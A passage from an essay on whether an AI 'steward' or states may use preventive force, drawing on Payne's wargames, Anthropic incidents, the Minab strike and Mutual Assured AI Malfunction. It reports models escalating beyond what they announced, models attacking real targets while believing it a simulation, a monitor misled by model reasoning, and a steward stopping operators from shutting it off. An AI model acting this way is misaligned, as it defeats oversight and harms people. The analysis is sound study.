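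The comparison matters because a last chance to act is a deadline, and a steward that behaves cautiously for years might behave quite differently once it concludes that it faces one. In every game about a shift in power, the models also argued for acting before the balance changed. The scenario's wording encouraged this, since the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, but people briefing a steward about a growing threat could easily use similar words.

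The models in Payne's games had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never used any of them. The most accommodating move they made was to return to their starting positions. They also sometimes predicted badly despite having good information. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, then forecast another threat just before the strike came. These were older models playing a game that somebody had to win, so the results are weak evidence about a system with different instructions. But they show that an AI system can escalate even without a human leader's fear of death or disgrace.

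### People who have done no wrong

A better forecast does not make anyone liable to attack. Even if the steward were 99 per cent certain that the laboratory would produce the pathogen, the person who would eventually make it might not work there yet. Scientists there who had never considered making it would still be in the position of McMahan's five-year-old boy, dangerous through no fault of their own.

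A steward can at least reduce the harm. If the supplier wrongly refuses an order, the laboratory loses some time and somebody can compensate it, but nobody can compensate a scientist who dies in a raid. Most of McMahan's argument concerns killing, so it has much less force against a cancelled order than against an invasion. Disabling the laboratory would fall somewhere in between, since innocent people would lose their work and some patients would go without their vaccines.

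Gentler intervention, however, usually requires wider surveillance. To cancel only the dangerous orders for synthetic DNA, a steward has to check every order. That is a small intrusion if, as Bostrom proposes, a few suppliers make all the world's synthetic DNA. But to stop people from building a weapon out of glass, metal and a battery, the steward would have to watch everybody all the time. It would then be intruding on billions of innocent people in order to do less harm to each suspect.

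Some threats might still be impossible to stop gently. If each of Bostrom's plotters would kill a million people, jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter would save far more lives than it ruined. McMahan could accept that as the lesser evil and still say that it wrongs the hundred. Better foresight would reduce the number of innocent people jailed for each plotter, perhaps to five or ten, but jailing them would still wrong them.

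### The rule set for others

Luban objects that a permission for one is a permission for all. Defenders of a steward could answer that their rule would apply to only one system, which would have a proven record and be under common control, much as the police may do things that other citizens may not. This would be a good answer if every government accepted the same steward.

The argument that an AI steward could escape the objections is much weaker if several governments or companies have their own stewards. If the rule is that a system may act early when its judgement is good enough, each owner will believe that its own system qualifies. Luban's rivals, A and B, would then be in the same position as before, but with software making the decisions instead of generals. Each steward would have to predict what the other was predicting, and both could act within seconds.

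Plans for a pivotal act have the same difficulty. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a developer who intends to stop everyone else by force makes cooperation harder long before it has the power to stop them. Competitors who learn of the plan have reason to hurry, and governments have reason to seize the company or sabotage it. Even if the developer means well, its competitors cannot safely assume so.

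The people who can switch the steward off may also come to fear it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a standoff in which people fear that an AI system is about to gain the upper hand, and the system anticipates that they may shut it down. Both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. The system in that discussion has the wrong goals, but a permission to act preventively could create the same standoff with a well-meaning one. If a steward forecast that a catastrophe would occur next year without it, the permission would seem to cover stopping its operators from switching it off, unless its designers had ruled this out.

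An AI steward's designers could forbid it from ever resisting shutdown. This would require it to accept a catastrophe it believed it could prevent, which is the restraint that strict theorists ask of states.

### Who would check the steward

In one way an AI system is easier to investigate than a government. Anthropic's researchers could restart their models from saved points, change the evidence and see whether the models acted differently. No inquiry could rerun the CIA's analysis from October 2002 without Curveball's claims to see what its analysts would have concluded.

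Asking the system to explain itself is less reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, a conclusion it based on what the models kept writing. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence. It also tested several automated monitors on the incidents. Some would have blocked the Mythos 5 attack, but one that read the model's reasoning would have missed it because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. A human panel that relied on a steward's own account could make the same mistake, especially if the steward knew far more than the panel.

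A long record of good behaviour might not settle the matter either. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had announced. The games are weak evidence of how a steward would behave, but people who had watched one handle a hundred small threats honestly would still not know how it would handle its first enormous one.

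Operators could also require a person to approve every action. The war with Iran shows why people disagree about how much protection this gives. Palantir's Maven, an AI targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

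Others dispute how much AI had to do with the Minab strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Minab is not a proven case of AI choosing the wrong target.

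The pace is worrying whatever the findings turn out to be. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. A large staff could spend longer than that on each target, but a person who has to approve hundreds of recommendations will find it hard to question many of them. If the intelligence is out of date, the person approving the strike may also be relying on the same outdated information the machine used.

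A steward with five years' warning could not use that excuse, because by its own account it would have time to show its evidence to somebody else, as Buchanan and Keohane would require of a state. Reviewers might be unable to reproduce its forecast, but they could check parts of it. They could ask the supplier what the laboratory had ordered, and ask the laboratory why, much as anyone with the right dimensions could have compared Iraq's aluminium tubes with its rockets. If the steward said that secrecy made even this impossible, the reviewers would have to trust it, just as governments that start preventive wars ask others to trust them.

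### Attacking a rival's AI project

Governments may have to decide whether to use preventive force long before anyone builds a steward. If one country seemed likely to gain a decisive lead in AI, others might attack its AI projects to prevent it. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran a company that supplies data for AI. They argue that such attacks are likely and that the threat of them could keep the peace.

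Their reasoning starts from a state that races to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate its rivals. Either way the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The possible attacks form a ladder:

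1. spying on the developers
2. secret sabotage, such as tampering with a system while it is in training
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same sites
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also propose ways to make mistakes less likely and less deadly, such as building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. An AI inspector might look through a rival's code and report only whether the project broke the agreed limits, without revealing any secrets.

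Any such attack would be preventive, since a company training an AI system is not about to attack anyone. The motive would be a coming shift in power, as in Fearon's oil field example. The evidence would also be poor. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

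Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to lose its project if any one rival thinks the risk is unacceptable, which leaves the decision to the most suspicious government. Suppose five rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will attack. Inspections would lower that chance if the suspicious government believed the inspectors.

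Training a large AI system often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that this makes sabotage easier to hide. But sabotage that goes unnoticed doesn't deter anyone. A developer whose system fails by accident may also blame a rival and retaliate.

The leading country could try to remove the motive by promising not to use its advantage to destroy other states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make such a promise believable, and they find two main obstacles. The first is that its power would grow, so a penalty large enough to restrain it today might look trivial once it could get its way everywhere. The second is that its intentions might change, because voters elect new leaders and leaders with overwhelming power may want different things.

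The usual penalties for breaking a promise would also be weak. American voters might not punish a president who deceived a foreign adversary to the country's benefit. Other states normally respond to a broken promise by refusing to trust the country that broke it, but a defeated rival might never get the chance to do so. Private ownership of the system would not help much. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power.

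They are more hopeful that a promise could prevent an attack when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get it first and a 30 per cent chance that it would then destroy its rivals' independence. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If that government would go to war over a risk of 5 per cent, a promise that lowers the last figure to 20 per cent would prevent the war by lowering the combined risk to 4 per cent. If the government were certain of the first two points, the same promise would lower the risk only from 30 to 20 per cent, and the government would still attack.

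Patell and Guest therefore look for stronger measures, including some that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals. A steward would need similar measures. Its owners could promise that it would act only against true catastrophes, but other governments would ask what the owners might later count as one.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that any country would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theory, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. Above all, the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

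The first of these reasons will weaken as AI improves. The last fits the historical record fairly well, since the countries whose nuclear sites were hit by preventive strikes (Iraq, Syria and Iran) had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if neither side had planned to attack a data centre.
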